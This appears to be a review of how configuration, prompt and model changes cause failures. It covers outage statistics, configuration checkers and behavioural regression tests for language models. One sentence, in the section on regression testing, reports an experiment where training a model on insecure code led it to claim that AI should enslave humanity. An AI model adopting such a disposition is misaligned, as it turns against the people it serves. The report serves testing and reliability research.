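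A dishonest provider could recognise an audit and send the test questions to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test meant to make this harder by using ordinary-looking prompts and sending each one to the API only once. For each prompt, the auditor generates many answers with a trusted copy of the model, scores them along with the API's answer, and records where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks spread out evenly over many prompts. If the ranks bunch together, the API is probably serving a different model.

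Outsiders don't have trusted copies of closed models such as GPT or Claude, so they can only compare a service's current answers with its past ones, and somebody must have collected enough of those before the change. For America.gov, an auditor would have needed to start on the first morning, put many questions to the public website and allow for its stored answers and its two models. Even with a clear statistical difference, the auditor could not have told whether somebody had edited the prompt, adjusted a filter or sent more questions to the other model.

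## How often non-code changes cause failures

The outages and AI failures described so far became public because they were large or strange, so they show how much harm a non-code update can do but not how common such failures are. Estimates of the share of outages caused by configuration range from about a tenth to a majority, partly because researchers counted different things.

### Counts of outage causes

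The *Introduction* to Google's book on site reliability engineering contains an often quoted figure that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. It gives no sample, period or method for the figure. The figure covers code as well as settings, since a "push" in the book means any change to a service's running software or its configuration, according to a reader's notes titled *Change Management*. Roth (2015) likewise wrote in *(Un)Reliability Budgets* that most outages of Google services result from deploying a change.

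Google's later *Results of Postmortem Analysis* counts code and configuration changes separately. Among thousands of the company's incident reports from 2010 to 2017, code releases triggered 37% of outages and configuration changes triggered 31%. The combined 68% is close to the older figure.

The share was lower at Facebook, where Tang and colleagues (2015) traced 16% of serious incidents over three months to configuration and most of the rest to software bugs. In 22% of the configuration cases, the new setting was valid but exposed a bug in the code, much as CrowdStrike's data file did.

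*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) collected 546 misconfigurations from a commercial storage product and four open-source systems. Because the sample contains only configuration errors, it can show what kinds of mistakes people make but not what share of failures those mistakes cause. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) reports that configuration problems made up 27% of technical support cases at a large American storage company. But a support case can be one customer who needs help with a setting, so this isn't a share of outages.

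For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues searched the web month by month for outages at 32 internet services from 2009 to 2015. They found 1,247 news stories and company reports about 597 unplanned outages. At least four of the researchers reviewed each outage and labelled its causes. They found no published cause for 355 outages and gave the other 242 a total of 340 labels, because one outage could have several.

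By their figures, misconfiguration accounts for 10% of the cause labels assigned to outages, behind hardware and software upgrades (16%), network failures (15%) and bugs (15%). The configuration label appears on 34 outages, which is 14% of those with a known cause and 6% of all outages. Any comparison with another study therefore depends on which percentage is used.

Gunawi and colleagues also avoided guessing at causes. If a company blamed "a configuration problem", they applied only the configuration label, although the phrase could mean that an operator had entered a wrong value or that a bug had corrupted the file. Even so, 13 of the 34 configuration outages are also labeled as bugs, and 9 as human error.

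A wrong value can also count as a bug. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu et al., 2019) covers software bugs that led to severe incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Changes in data format were among the most common, at 21%. Typically, engineers upgrade one component and change the layout of a table that another component still reads in the old way. Mytton, in a blog post about cloud outages, reports that another 7% of the bugs in the study were constants with the wrong value, which would have been configuration errors if the program had read them from a settings file.

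All these figures describe systems from before 2020, and a newer count puts configuration higher. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) sorts the incident reports that Azure and Google Cloud published in 2020 into seven classes of cause. Configuration errors were the most common, by a wide margin for outages that hit several regions. Within a single region, overload and failing machines were also leading causes.

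That difference could arise if companies release code region by region but send settings everywhere at once. It could also arise if companies explain their largest outages more carefully than small ones. Companies gave no cause in 45.7% of the reports, and the researchers left out Amazon's cloud because Amazon had stated a cause for only 2.1% of events. Gunawi and colleagues started from news coverage of many kinds of service, so the two studies don't show that configuration errors became more common between 2015 and 2020.

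Researchers have collected more recent incident reports, though mostly for other purposes. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test set for tools that diagnose incidents, contains 950 reports from five cloud services, and 911 of them include a root cause. But 429 of the 950 come from one company, Atlassian, so a breakdown of causes would largely reflect Atlassian's problems.

*Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) studies the changes that engineers made after incidents at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. These changes were disproportionately in code repositories that hold a lot of configuration. The researchers think much of this work makes infrastructure and settings more reliable. The paper doesn't look at causes, and settings didn't necessarily cause the incidents, since an engineer can also respond to a code bug by changing a time limit.

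### Risk per change

None of these shares shows whether a configuration change is riskier than a code release, because that also depends on how many changes of each kind the company made.

Suppose a company has 100 outages in a year, with triggers in the same proportions as Google's, so 37 follow code releases and 31 follow configuration changes. The company made 2,000 code releases, but nobody counted the configuration changes, so the table uses a high and a low guess for their number.

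| Type of change | Changes in the year | Outages that followed | Outages per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code releases | 2,000 | 37 | 18.5 |
| Configuration changes (high guess) | 20,000 | 31 | 1.6 |
| Configuration changes (low guess) | 500 | 31 | 62 |

A code release is about 12 times as likely as a configuration change to cause an outage under the high guess, but less than a third as likely under the low guess. Configuration changes account for 31% of outages under both.

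The share of outages caused by configuration changes is still useful for deciding where to spend effort, because even a perfect process for those changes could prevent at most 31 of this company's 100 outages.

Large internet companies are probably nearer the high guess. Facebook made thousands of configuration changes a day, so each one must have been very unlikely to cause a serious incident. Cloudflare made 476 rule changes in the 60 days before its 2019 outage. One failure in that many changes is a rate of about 1 in 500, which overestimates the risk per change because a period that ends with an outage always includes at least one failure.

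CrowdStrike's 10 to 12 content updates a day come to about 4,000 a year, so one disaster in a year is a risk of about 1 in 4,000 per update. If the $5.4 billion estimate of losses is right, the average loss is over $1 million per update. One event is far too few to measure a rate, but it shows why the damage from each failure matters as well as the number of failures.

The number of changes can also make failure rates misleading. A team that splits one release into ten smaller ones may lower its failure rate per change while having the same number of outages. And if staff generally send only harmless-looking changes by the fast route, as Cloudflare's engineers did in December 2025, that route could have a lower failure rate than the slow one, even though any given change would be safer on the slow one.

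### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

The count also depends on how researchers classify an outage with several causes. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed along with many other Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) gives the official duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes.

The Next Web's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July update defect* (2026) describes Microsoft's preliminary findings. In July, Microsoft updated its network gateway servers, which carry traffic for Microsoft 365. The update passed load tests and at first ran worldwide without trouble, but it contained a defect that caused lock contention, in which many parts of a program wait for something that only one can use at a time. Under certain loads, the waiting parts used up a server's processor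 time and memory. The problem is worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had mostly tested on weaker ones.

On 12 November nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was out of service. Traffic from Microsoft Teams then moved to the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Some servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to healthy ones, and those stopped responding too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft's usual rollback and feature flags couldn't quickly undo a change from several months earlier, so engineers wrote a new update that restored the old Windows code.

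Microsoft first blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated issue from the day before. Its final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, instead attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance and adds a third condition, the daily peak in North American traffic. Microsoft calls the combination of maintenance and peak traffic normal and says it would not have caused a disruption without the defect. The defect was "specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online" and absent from standard Windows.

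A researcher could therefore file this outage under code, configuration, maintenance or load. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that keep online services running, settles such cases by classifying each fault by the kind of mistake. A patch whose only defect is a wrong setting counts as a configuration fault even if it arrives as source code, and a hidden defect that a feature flag switches on counts as a code bug.

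| Rule for counting | Likely label for the Microsoft 365 outage |
|---|---|
| Label every cause that the company reports, as Gunawi and colleagues did | Bug, upgrade and load, and perhaps configuration |
| Classify the kind of mistake, as in *SRE-Marathon* | Code bug |
| Count the last changes before the failure | Planned maintenance and the shift of Teams traffic |
| Count the change that introduced the defect | The July update |

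Microsoft's summary uses "configuration" to mean the setup in which the defect appeared, and it doesn't list a settings change among the triggers. The July update was program code and had been through load tests. Someone who searched incident reports for "configuration" could wrongly count this as a failure of a non-code update.

Failures triggered by non-code changes can just as easily be classed as code bugs. The rule in *SRE-Marathon* would probably class Cloudflare's December 2025 outage that way, although a kill switch sent by the fast route triggered it. To find out whether the fast route is riskier, researchers would have to record which route each change took, because labels such as "bug" and "configuration" don't include that information.

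### Prompt changes in software repositories

Open-source developers usually write prompts into the program's source files, so version control records every edit. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used this history to study 1,262 prompt changes in 243 GitHub projects, up to August 2024.

The study searched 1,568 fairly popular and active projects that contained prompts and found prompt changes in 243 of them, with about five changes each on average. It probably missed some, because developers often assemble a prompt from fragments that the search tool can't put back together. Companies that run chatbots may also edit their prompts far more often than these projects do.

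Most of the prompt edits added or altered instructions. The study covered 931 commits, which are saved sets of edits with a short message from the developer. Only 204 of the messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were vague, such as "Update prompts". The other 62, under 7% of the total, gave some detail about what had changed or why.

A language model sorted the commits by purpose, labelling 59.7% as new features, 18.9% as bug fixes and 14.5% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). These shares are rough, since the researchers cite an accuracy of only 51% for this kind of sorting.

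Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, only 7 had test cases or example inputs that researchers could use to run the old and new prompts and compare the answers. Developers in the other projects may have tried their prompts by hand, but they left nothing that an outsider could rerun.

Some edits made a prompt contradict itself. One developer told a model to write code in chunks of 150 lines but left in a later instruction to write the next 400. A language model flagged 205 possible contradictions, and two of the researchers confirmed 15 of them, about 1% of all the prompt changes studied.

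The study classifies edits but doesn't classify the people who made them, and everyone in the sample was working in a code repository. It therefore can't show how often a product manager or a lawyer changes a company's prompt. Although the prompts were stored alongside the code, few of the changes came with a useful description or a test that others could repeat. So putting prompts in a repository doesn't automatically give them the other safeguards that code has.

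*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) attributes 24.5% of incidents to configuration. Wrong settings account for 13.1%, updates that clashed with other components or versions for 6.4%, and missing or overly rigid settings for 5.0%. In one example, engineers set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance, and in another, a fixed limit on prompt size held back the service during traffic surges. These faults are more like Anthropic's misconfigured servers in 2025 than like a system prompt that makes a chatbot answer badly.

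Bad prompt and model updates are harder to count than outages. Gunawi and colleagues looked for services that became unavailable to many users, and a search like theirs would miss the GPT-4o update of April 2025 because ChatGPT kept answering. The explanations from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic cover individual failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The Codex team's review of two months of its own prompt changes comes closest, but it covers only one product.

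## Experiments on catching bad configuration before release

Researchers test a checking tool by running it on settings they know are faulty and counting how many it catches, because counts of outages can't show whether an earlier check would have prevented them. They also run it on good settings, because a tool that often raises false alarms delays safe changes.

The computer scientist Tianyin Xu co-wrote the studies of four such tools, SPEX, PCheck, Ctest and Ciri. The later studies compare their tools with the earlier ones, so those comparisons are not independent.

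### Syntax, types and schemas

The simplest checks look only at the file. A syntax check tests whether a program can read the file. A type check tests whether each value is the kind the program expects, so it rejects the word "ten" where a number belongs. Some companies build types into the language engineers use to write settings. Facebook's engineers define the structure of their settings with Python and Thrift, a notation for typed data, according to *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (2024).

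A schema is a set of written rules for a file. Cloudflare's network failed in November 2025 because duplicates pushed its feature file over a limit of 200 entries. If such a file were just a list of feature names, this schema would describe it:

```
{
  "type": "array",
  "items": { "type": "string" },
  "maxItems": 200,
  "uniqueItems": true
}
```

It requires a list of text entries, with no more than 200 of them and no repeats. A validator using this schema would treat these files as follows:

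| Feature file | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 60 different names | Accepted | |
| 60 names, each listed twice | Rejected | Repeated entries |
| 201 different names | Rejected | Too many entries |
| 60 names and the number 7 | Rejected | One entry isn't text |
| A file that breaks off halfway | Rejected | The validator can't read it |
| 60 different names, one misspelt | Accepted | The schema has no list of real features |

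The second file has only 120 entries, so the rule against repeated entries would have caught a fault like Cloudflare's before the file reached the limit.

Suppose a programmer saves memory by lowering the program's limit from 200 features to 100, and nobody updates the schema. A file with 120 different feature names passes every rule in the schema but stops the program. CrowdStrike's validator failed in the same way, because the template's definition file didn't match the sensor. A stricter validator wouldn't help, since the file obeys the schema. The program could take its limit from the schema, so that the two always match.

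Written rules go out of date. *ConfInLog* (2021) notes that the manual for the Apache web server gave a range of 0 to 32,767 for one setting because of an old mistake. Anyone who wrote a schema from the manual would have copied the error.

A file can also match an accurate schema and still be wrong for the task. *Doc2CI* (2026) tested language models on writing the files that tell an online service how to build and test a program. Nearly a third of the files violated the service's schema. When the researchers returned the error messages to the model, it repaired two thirds of the invalid files in one round. But only 41.3% of the files they sampled were usable without changes. In many of the rest, the model had left out or misunderstood the instruction the task required.

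### Inferring the rules from source code

Writing rules by hand takes a lot of work, because a large program can have hundreds of settings. *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes SPEX, a tool that infers the rules from the program's code. It follows the variable that holds each setting through the program. If the program passes the value to a function that opens files, the value must be a file path. If the program compares the value with fixed numbers, those numbers probably mark its limits. For example, the directory server OpenLDAP raises one setting to 4 if it is lower and reduces it to 255 if it is higher. SPEX inferred a range of 4 to 255, which the manual didn't mention.

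SPEX inferred 3,800 rules from one commercial storage system and six open-source servers. The researchers checked them all by hand and found over 90% correct in most categories. For OpenLDAP, though, only 73% of the inferred ranges were correct, and enforcing the wrong ones would block valid settings.

Next, the researchers ran each program with values that broke the rules. They found 743 cases in which a program reacted badly and didn't tell the user which setting was at fault. In 599 of these, the program silently changed or ignored the value. Developers had confirmed or fixed 364 cases by the time of publication, but some disagreed that there was a problem. For example, OpenLDAP crashed if a user asked for more than 16 listener threads, a limit that wasn't in its manual. Its developer refused to change the code or the manual because the setting was invalid.

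To estimate SPEX's benefit, Xu and colleagues examined 392 past configuration problems in four of the systems. They judged that SPEX could have helped avoid 113 (29%). In 76 of the storage company's 246 cases, the setting obeyed the rules but didn't do what the customer wanted.

SPEX also depends on the program's own checks, because it infers a range where the code compares a value with a constant. CrowdStrike's interpreter had no check on the number of values it received, so SPEX would probably have found no limit on that number.

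### Running the code early

Many programs read a setting when they start but don't use it until much later, perhaps only when something else has failed, so an error in the setting can stay hidden until then. In Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, these latent errors make up 48% of the configuration problems that customers reported to a large storage company, but 75% of the severe ones.

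In one case, an administrator configured Squid, a server that forwards users' web requests, with the path of a program that didn't exist. Squid ran normally for days because it didn't need the program until it rotated its logs. It then hung for more than seven hours, and the diagnosis took 48 hours. Squid's developers added a startup check that the file exists, but a file of the wrong type would still pass.

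PCheck catches these errors by running the relevant code in advance. It analyses the program, extracts the instructions that will later use each setting and puts them in a small checking routine that runs at startup. Some of those instructions might overwrite files or send data, so PCheck replaces them with harmless ones. Instead of writing to a file, for example, the routine checks with the operating system whether the program has permission to write to it. If the routine hits an error, PCheck reports the setting.

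Xu and colleagues tested PCheck on 58 latent configuration errors across six systems. It caught 15 of the 21 that had caused real failures and 29 of the 37 that the researchers had found themselves, 76% in all. Another tool, which infers only the type of each setting, caught 26. It can identify a setting as a file name but not how the program will use the file, so it accepts a read-only file that the program needs to write to.

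The researchers also ran PCheck on 830 configuration files from mailing lists and technical forums. It reported 282 errors and raised only three false alarms, but 188 of the 282 were errors only on the researchers' own machines, which might, for example, lack a folder named in the file. Those settings were probably correct on the computers they came from. A company would therefore need to run PCheck on the machines that will use the settings, or many of its warnings would be useless.

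PCheck can't run code that depends on requests that haven't arrived yet. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed when it compared the new rule with activity on the computer, so a tool like PCheck might have missed the fault. PCheck also can't detect a valid value that has a bad effect, such as a time limit that is too short.

### Running existing tests with live settings

Mature programs come with thousands of automated tests, but these usually run with default settings or ones the test's author chose. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) reused such tests to check the settings a company actually runs. They call a test reused this way a Ctest.

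The researchers first changed how each program loads its settings, so that a test could read values from the live system or from a proposed change. They then recorded which settings each test used and ran the test with other valid values for them. A test that failed on a valid value probably depended on a particular one, so they didn't use that test to check that setting. When an engineer changes a setting, only the tests that use that setting need to run.

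Ctests can catch failures triggered by valid configuration values. Hadoop, a system for processing data across many machines, has a setting that turns on authorisation checks. Changing it from "false" to "true" made Hadoop run code with an undiscovered bug, which caused one kind of request to fail. A schema check would accept "true", but a Ctest that made this request failed and exposed the bug.

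The researchers generated 7,974 Ctests from five open-source systems and replayed 64 real failures from public bug reports. Wrong settings caused 51 of these failures, and valid settings that exposed bugs caused the other 13. The unmodified Ctests caught 51 of the 64 failures. They caught 62 after the researchers rewrote some of them, mostly by deleting lines that reset a setting. The researchers already knew which failures they were looking for, so the first result is the better guide to what a company could expect from the automatic method. No existing test ran the faulty code behind the remaining two failures.

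Sun and colleagues also tried 1,055 invented errors, and the Ctests missed 300. In 226 of those cases, the tests either didn't trigger the harmful effect or didn't check for it. The other 74 had no visible effect because the program corrected or hid the error.

The study reports no false alarms on 92 configuration files from public Docker images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. The Ctests rejected 85 values, and 76 of them were correct inside their own package. Those 76 failed because the researchers' server lacked a certain file or address, or because the tests came from a newer version of the program. The researchers counted them as real detections of a mismatch, but a company whose test machines differ from its live servers would probably call them false alarms.

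*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) addresses this mismatch for rules about who may open which pages. Its tests use the live program, settings and data but run separately so they don't affect users. Administrators can supply access logs as a source of requests to try.

### Language models as checkers

A language model can check a configuration file without hand-written rules or existing tests. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Ciri, a tool that gives the model a configuration file or a proposed change, a few worked examples and some of the code that uses the settings. Ciri queries the model several times with the same question and takes the most common answer.

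The researchers tested eight models on ten open-source systems. They also tried the best five on the 51 wrong settings from the Ctest study, which allows a comparison of several methods on the same faults:

| Method | Wrong settings caught, of 51 | Bugs exposed by valid settings, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | 3 | 0 |
| PCheck (upper estimate) | 41 | 0 |
| Ctest, as generated | 41 | 10 |
| Ctest, some tests rewritten | 51 | 11 |
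| Ciri with Claude 3 Opus | 45 | Not tested |

The type checker caught 26 of the 58 faults (45%) in the PCheck study but only 5% in another set, because the PCheck collection contained far more type and format errors. A detection rate therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. The mix in a real company may be different again. Xu and colleagues cite Facebook's finding that 42% of the configuration errors behind its high-impact incidents were obvious ones such as typos.

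Ciri took 10 to 70 seconds per file, while Ctest took 20 to 230 minutes. Lian and colleagues suggest using a model while an engineer is still writing the change and running the slower tests afterwards.

Claude 3 Opus made only one incorrect detection on the 51 real faults, but every case contained a fault, so this doesn't measure how often the model would flag a good file. To measure that, the researchers built artificial files, half of them with an error. When a model named a particular setting as wrong, it was right only 40% to 60% of the time on average, depending on the model. Claude 3 Sonnet had the best overall score on these files but caught the fewest real faults of the five models, 33 of 51.

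The models were good at spotting badly formed or out-of-range values but often missed errors involving two related settings or a change between versions of a program. They also did better with settings that appear often on the web, so they would be at a disadvantage with a company's internal files, such as Cloudflare's feature file. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much stronger, but even a strong model needs to see the relevant code to know that a program's limit has changed.

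More recent systems often combine models with fixed rules. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026), a rule-based program corrects what it can, a language model repairs the rest, and the program checks the model's repairs. The study counts a file as repaired if it fits the official schema and no longer triggers warnings from the detection tools. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) trains models on the findings of several rule-based tools so that one model can learn a wider range of errors.

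*SmartHomeSecure* (2026) tested four models on 100 smart-home configuration files, all with deliberately inserted errors. Three models found the errors in every file, and the fourth reported no errors in 12 of them. A tool that flagged every file would also have scored 100%, as it would have on Ciri's 51 real faults.

### From known faults to live changes

Faulty changes are rare in live use, so false alarms matter more than they appear to in an experiment. On Ciri's artificial files, Claude 3 Sonnet flagged 85% of the faulty ones, and 75% of its warnings were right. Since half the files were good, it must have flagged about 28% of the good ones. If a company made 1,000 changes and 10 were faulty, the model would, at the same rates, catch eight or nine of the faulty changes but also flag about 280 good ones. Only about 3% of its warnings would be right.

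The real failures in these studies come largely from public reports about open-source software, so they leave out faults that nobody noticed or reported. A language model may also have seen the reports during training. The Ctest collection has been public since 2020, and Ciri's models learned from large amounts of public text, so the 51 real faults used to test Ciri could have been easier for them to recognise.

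Few studies follow a checker in daily use. *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* reports that companies rarely use checkers based on machine learning in live systems because these always make some errors. Meta has run many automatic checks, though these are canary tests. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* gives a hypothetical example in which a safe change passes three checks 86% of the time, but only 23% of the time after the company adds three more, one of them very unreliable. Meta now measures how often each check fails on a setting that no program uses, and skips the unreliable ones. It has since seen one large incident that a skipped check might have caught.

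## Experiments on catching bad prompt and model changes

Checkers such as Ctest look for settings that make a program crash or return an error, but a bad prompt or model update rarely does either. Engineers can catch one with a behavioural regression test, which gives the model the same tasks before and after a change and compares the results.

### Why ordinary software tests fit poorly

An ordinary test runs part of a program on a fixed input and compares the output with the correct result. If a test that passed yesterday fails today, a change has almost certainly broken something.

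An unchanged language model can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents, which are programs that let a language model edit files and run commands. They ran 12 setups ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The gap between a setup's best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make the model always pick the most likely next word, didn't remove the variation.

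In one example, two runs of the same agent began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

Many tasks also have no single right answer. Two good replies to a customer's complaint may not have a sentence in common, so a test can't just compare the text.

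A small edit can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In ordinary software, engineers can often work out which functions an edit affects and rerun only their tests. But a model processes its whole system prompt for every answer, so an instruction about answer length may change how well it writes code. New weights can have stranger effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code led it to generate claims that AI should enslave humanity.

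Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, showed that almost every model update would count as faulty under the ordinary rule that one failed test means a bug. They used five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to label online comments as toxic or not. They tried four prompts on two collections of comments and treated every pair of an older and a newer version as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons. When it rose, the new version still nearly always mislabeled at least one comment that the old one had labeled correctly.

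The same update could also help one prompt and hurt another. On one collection, the simplest prompt scored 9.6 points lower with the June 2023 version than with the March version, while a prompt with two worked examples scored about 4 points higher. Chance doesn't explain most of the new errors, because when the researchers asked each question 20 times, 64% of the errors came from questions the model answered the same way every time.

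These models are now obsolete. Accuracy was also a weak measure for one of the collections, because only 41 of its 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study.

### Sensitivity to wording and format

A prompt edit can change a model's results without changing the prompt's meaning. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including commas and hash signs, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 points for three small open models and 46 points for GPT-4o. A much larger version of one of the open models was just as sensitive.

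These gaps exaggerate the risk of a typical edit because they compare the best of 30 characters with the worst. GPT-4o scored 33% with a question mark and 79% with an at sign, but averaged 69%.

Some newer models are still sensitive to the form of a prompt. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether contract clauses included a promise not to sue. It got 53.9% of 154 clauses right with a prompt that included worked examples, and 92.9% without them. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling the premises of a logic puzzle changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but rewriting the premises lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11 points.

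Other experiments found that changing the prompt format had little effect. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on electricity grid calculations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 37% to 38% of its answers within 5% of the correct value in all four prompt formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best format on a set of 50 cases was not its best on a new set of 100, possibly by chance.

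*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) shows why researchers should also repeat the original prompt. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer as before for 82.5% to 91.7% of the video clips when the instructions were reworded, and for about 89% or 90% when the original prompt was repeated. Without the repeats, the researchers might have blamed the wording for changes that were mostly random.

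The number of instructions also matters. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules at once. With 80 rules or more, no model ever followed all of them. This is a strict standard, since a model that independently follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 less than 2% of the time. At 160 rules, whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message usually mattered at least as much as their format, but the better place depended on the model.

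In a survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 12.1% of deployed agents had system prompts longer than 10,000 tokens, and interviews suggested that such prompts often grow as teams add exceptions and policies. An engineer who adds a line to such a prompt has little basis for predicting its effect and needs to test the change.

### Running a behavioural regression test

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set of test tasks that covers the product's main uses and its past failures. A company would rerun these tasks whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the documents the model uses. It would then compare the new answers with the earlier ones to find new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive data, but the wording would not have to match.

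Engineers then run the old and new versions on every task, preferably several times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour engineers want to measure and can make scores vary more from one question to the next.

For some tasks, a program can then grade the answers by running the code that the model wrote or counting the words in a reply. These exact checks are cheap to run and consistent, but they can't measure qualities such as tact. People can judge tact, but they are slow and sometimes disagree.

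A third option is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used model judges for requirements that a simple program couldn't check, and found 95.6% agreement between a sample of their verdicts and human ones.

Models used as judges have biases. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists preferences based on an answer's position in a pair (5% to 15%), and preferences for longer answers (10% to 20%) and answers from the judge's own model family (10% to 25%). These biases vary a lot. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference based on length among 21 judges on one set of questions. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones.

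Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be perfect, because biases that are the same before and after a change cancel out. The exception is a change that falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. Biases also fail to cancel when the change affects something the judge is biased about. A judge that favours long answers will give a lower score to a prompt that makes answers shorter, even if they are just as good, and a judge that favours its own model family will overrate a new model from that family.

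Engineers also need a rule for comparing the two sets of grades. An overall score is simple, but it can hide large changes. When researchers added distracting text to the logic puzzles in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% went from wrong to right, so its average barely moved. *ReCatcher* (2025) found that GPT-4o handled missing imports (references to outside code that a program needs) worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

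Ma and colleagues recommend comparing slices, which are groups of related tasks. In one of their collections, 90% of the new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the collection. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping for coding agents. It runs a few tasks from each slice on the new version and uses the agent's logs to rank the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. It ranked the slices that had got worse higher than a random order did.

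Comparing more slices produces more false alarms, though. If engineers compare 20 independent slices and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, they have a 64% chance of at least one. Standard corrections require stronger evidence from each comparison. When *evalci* (2026) applied one to a public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant.

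Finally, a company has to choose a release threshold, meaning how large a drop it will tolerate and how sure it must be before it blocks a change. These choices determine how many tasks the test needs. Such tests are still uncommon. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that AI agent projects relied mostly on conventional tests and tested agents' behavior over several steps much less systematically.

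### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the old version completes 70% of tasks and the new one would complete 67%. For one run per task, Miller's formula comes down to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

n is the number of tasks per version, d is the drop to detect (0.03), and V measures how much the difference between the two versions varies from task to task. The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (80% power). With unrounded values, the squared sum is 7.849.

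If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, V is the sum of the two variances:

V = 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.4311

n = 7.849 × 0.4311 / 0.0009 ≈ 3,760

If both versions get the same tasks, engineers can compare them task by task. Suppose the results differ on 10% of tasks. The new version fails 6.5% that the old one passed and passes 3.5% that the old one failed, which gives the 3-point drop:

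V = 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991

n = 7.849 × 0.0991 / 0.0009 ≈ 864

Pairing cuts the number of tasks by more than three quarters because a hard task is hard for both versions, so its difficulty cancels out. But assuming that results differ on only 10% of tasks is optimistic, since GPT-5.5's answers to the video questions differed on 10% to 11% of clips even when the prompt hadn't changed. If results differ on 20% of tasks, the test needs about 1,740 tasks.

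Running an evaluation several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's 198-question example, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several runs can reveal differences several times smaller than a single run can.

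Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, at the typical level of variation, detecting a 2-point change on their 500 coding problems takes nine full runs of each version, and a 1-point change takes 36. By the same calculation, a 3-point change takes four runs, or 2,000 attempts per version. These runs would show only whether the agent had got worse at those 500 problems. Miller's formula can be used to estimate whether it had got worse at customers' work in general, by treating the test's tasks as a random sample of all possible tasks.

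A small test set combined with a lenient threshold can let most bad changes through. Suppose a company tests two versions on the same 200 tasks, their results differ on 10% of those tasks, and it blocks only statistically significant drops. It would release a version that is really 3 points worse about three times out of four.

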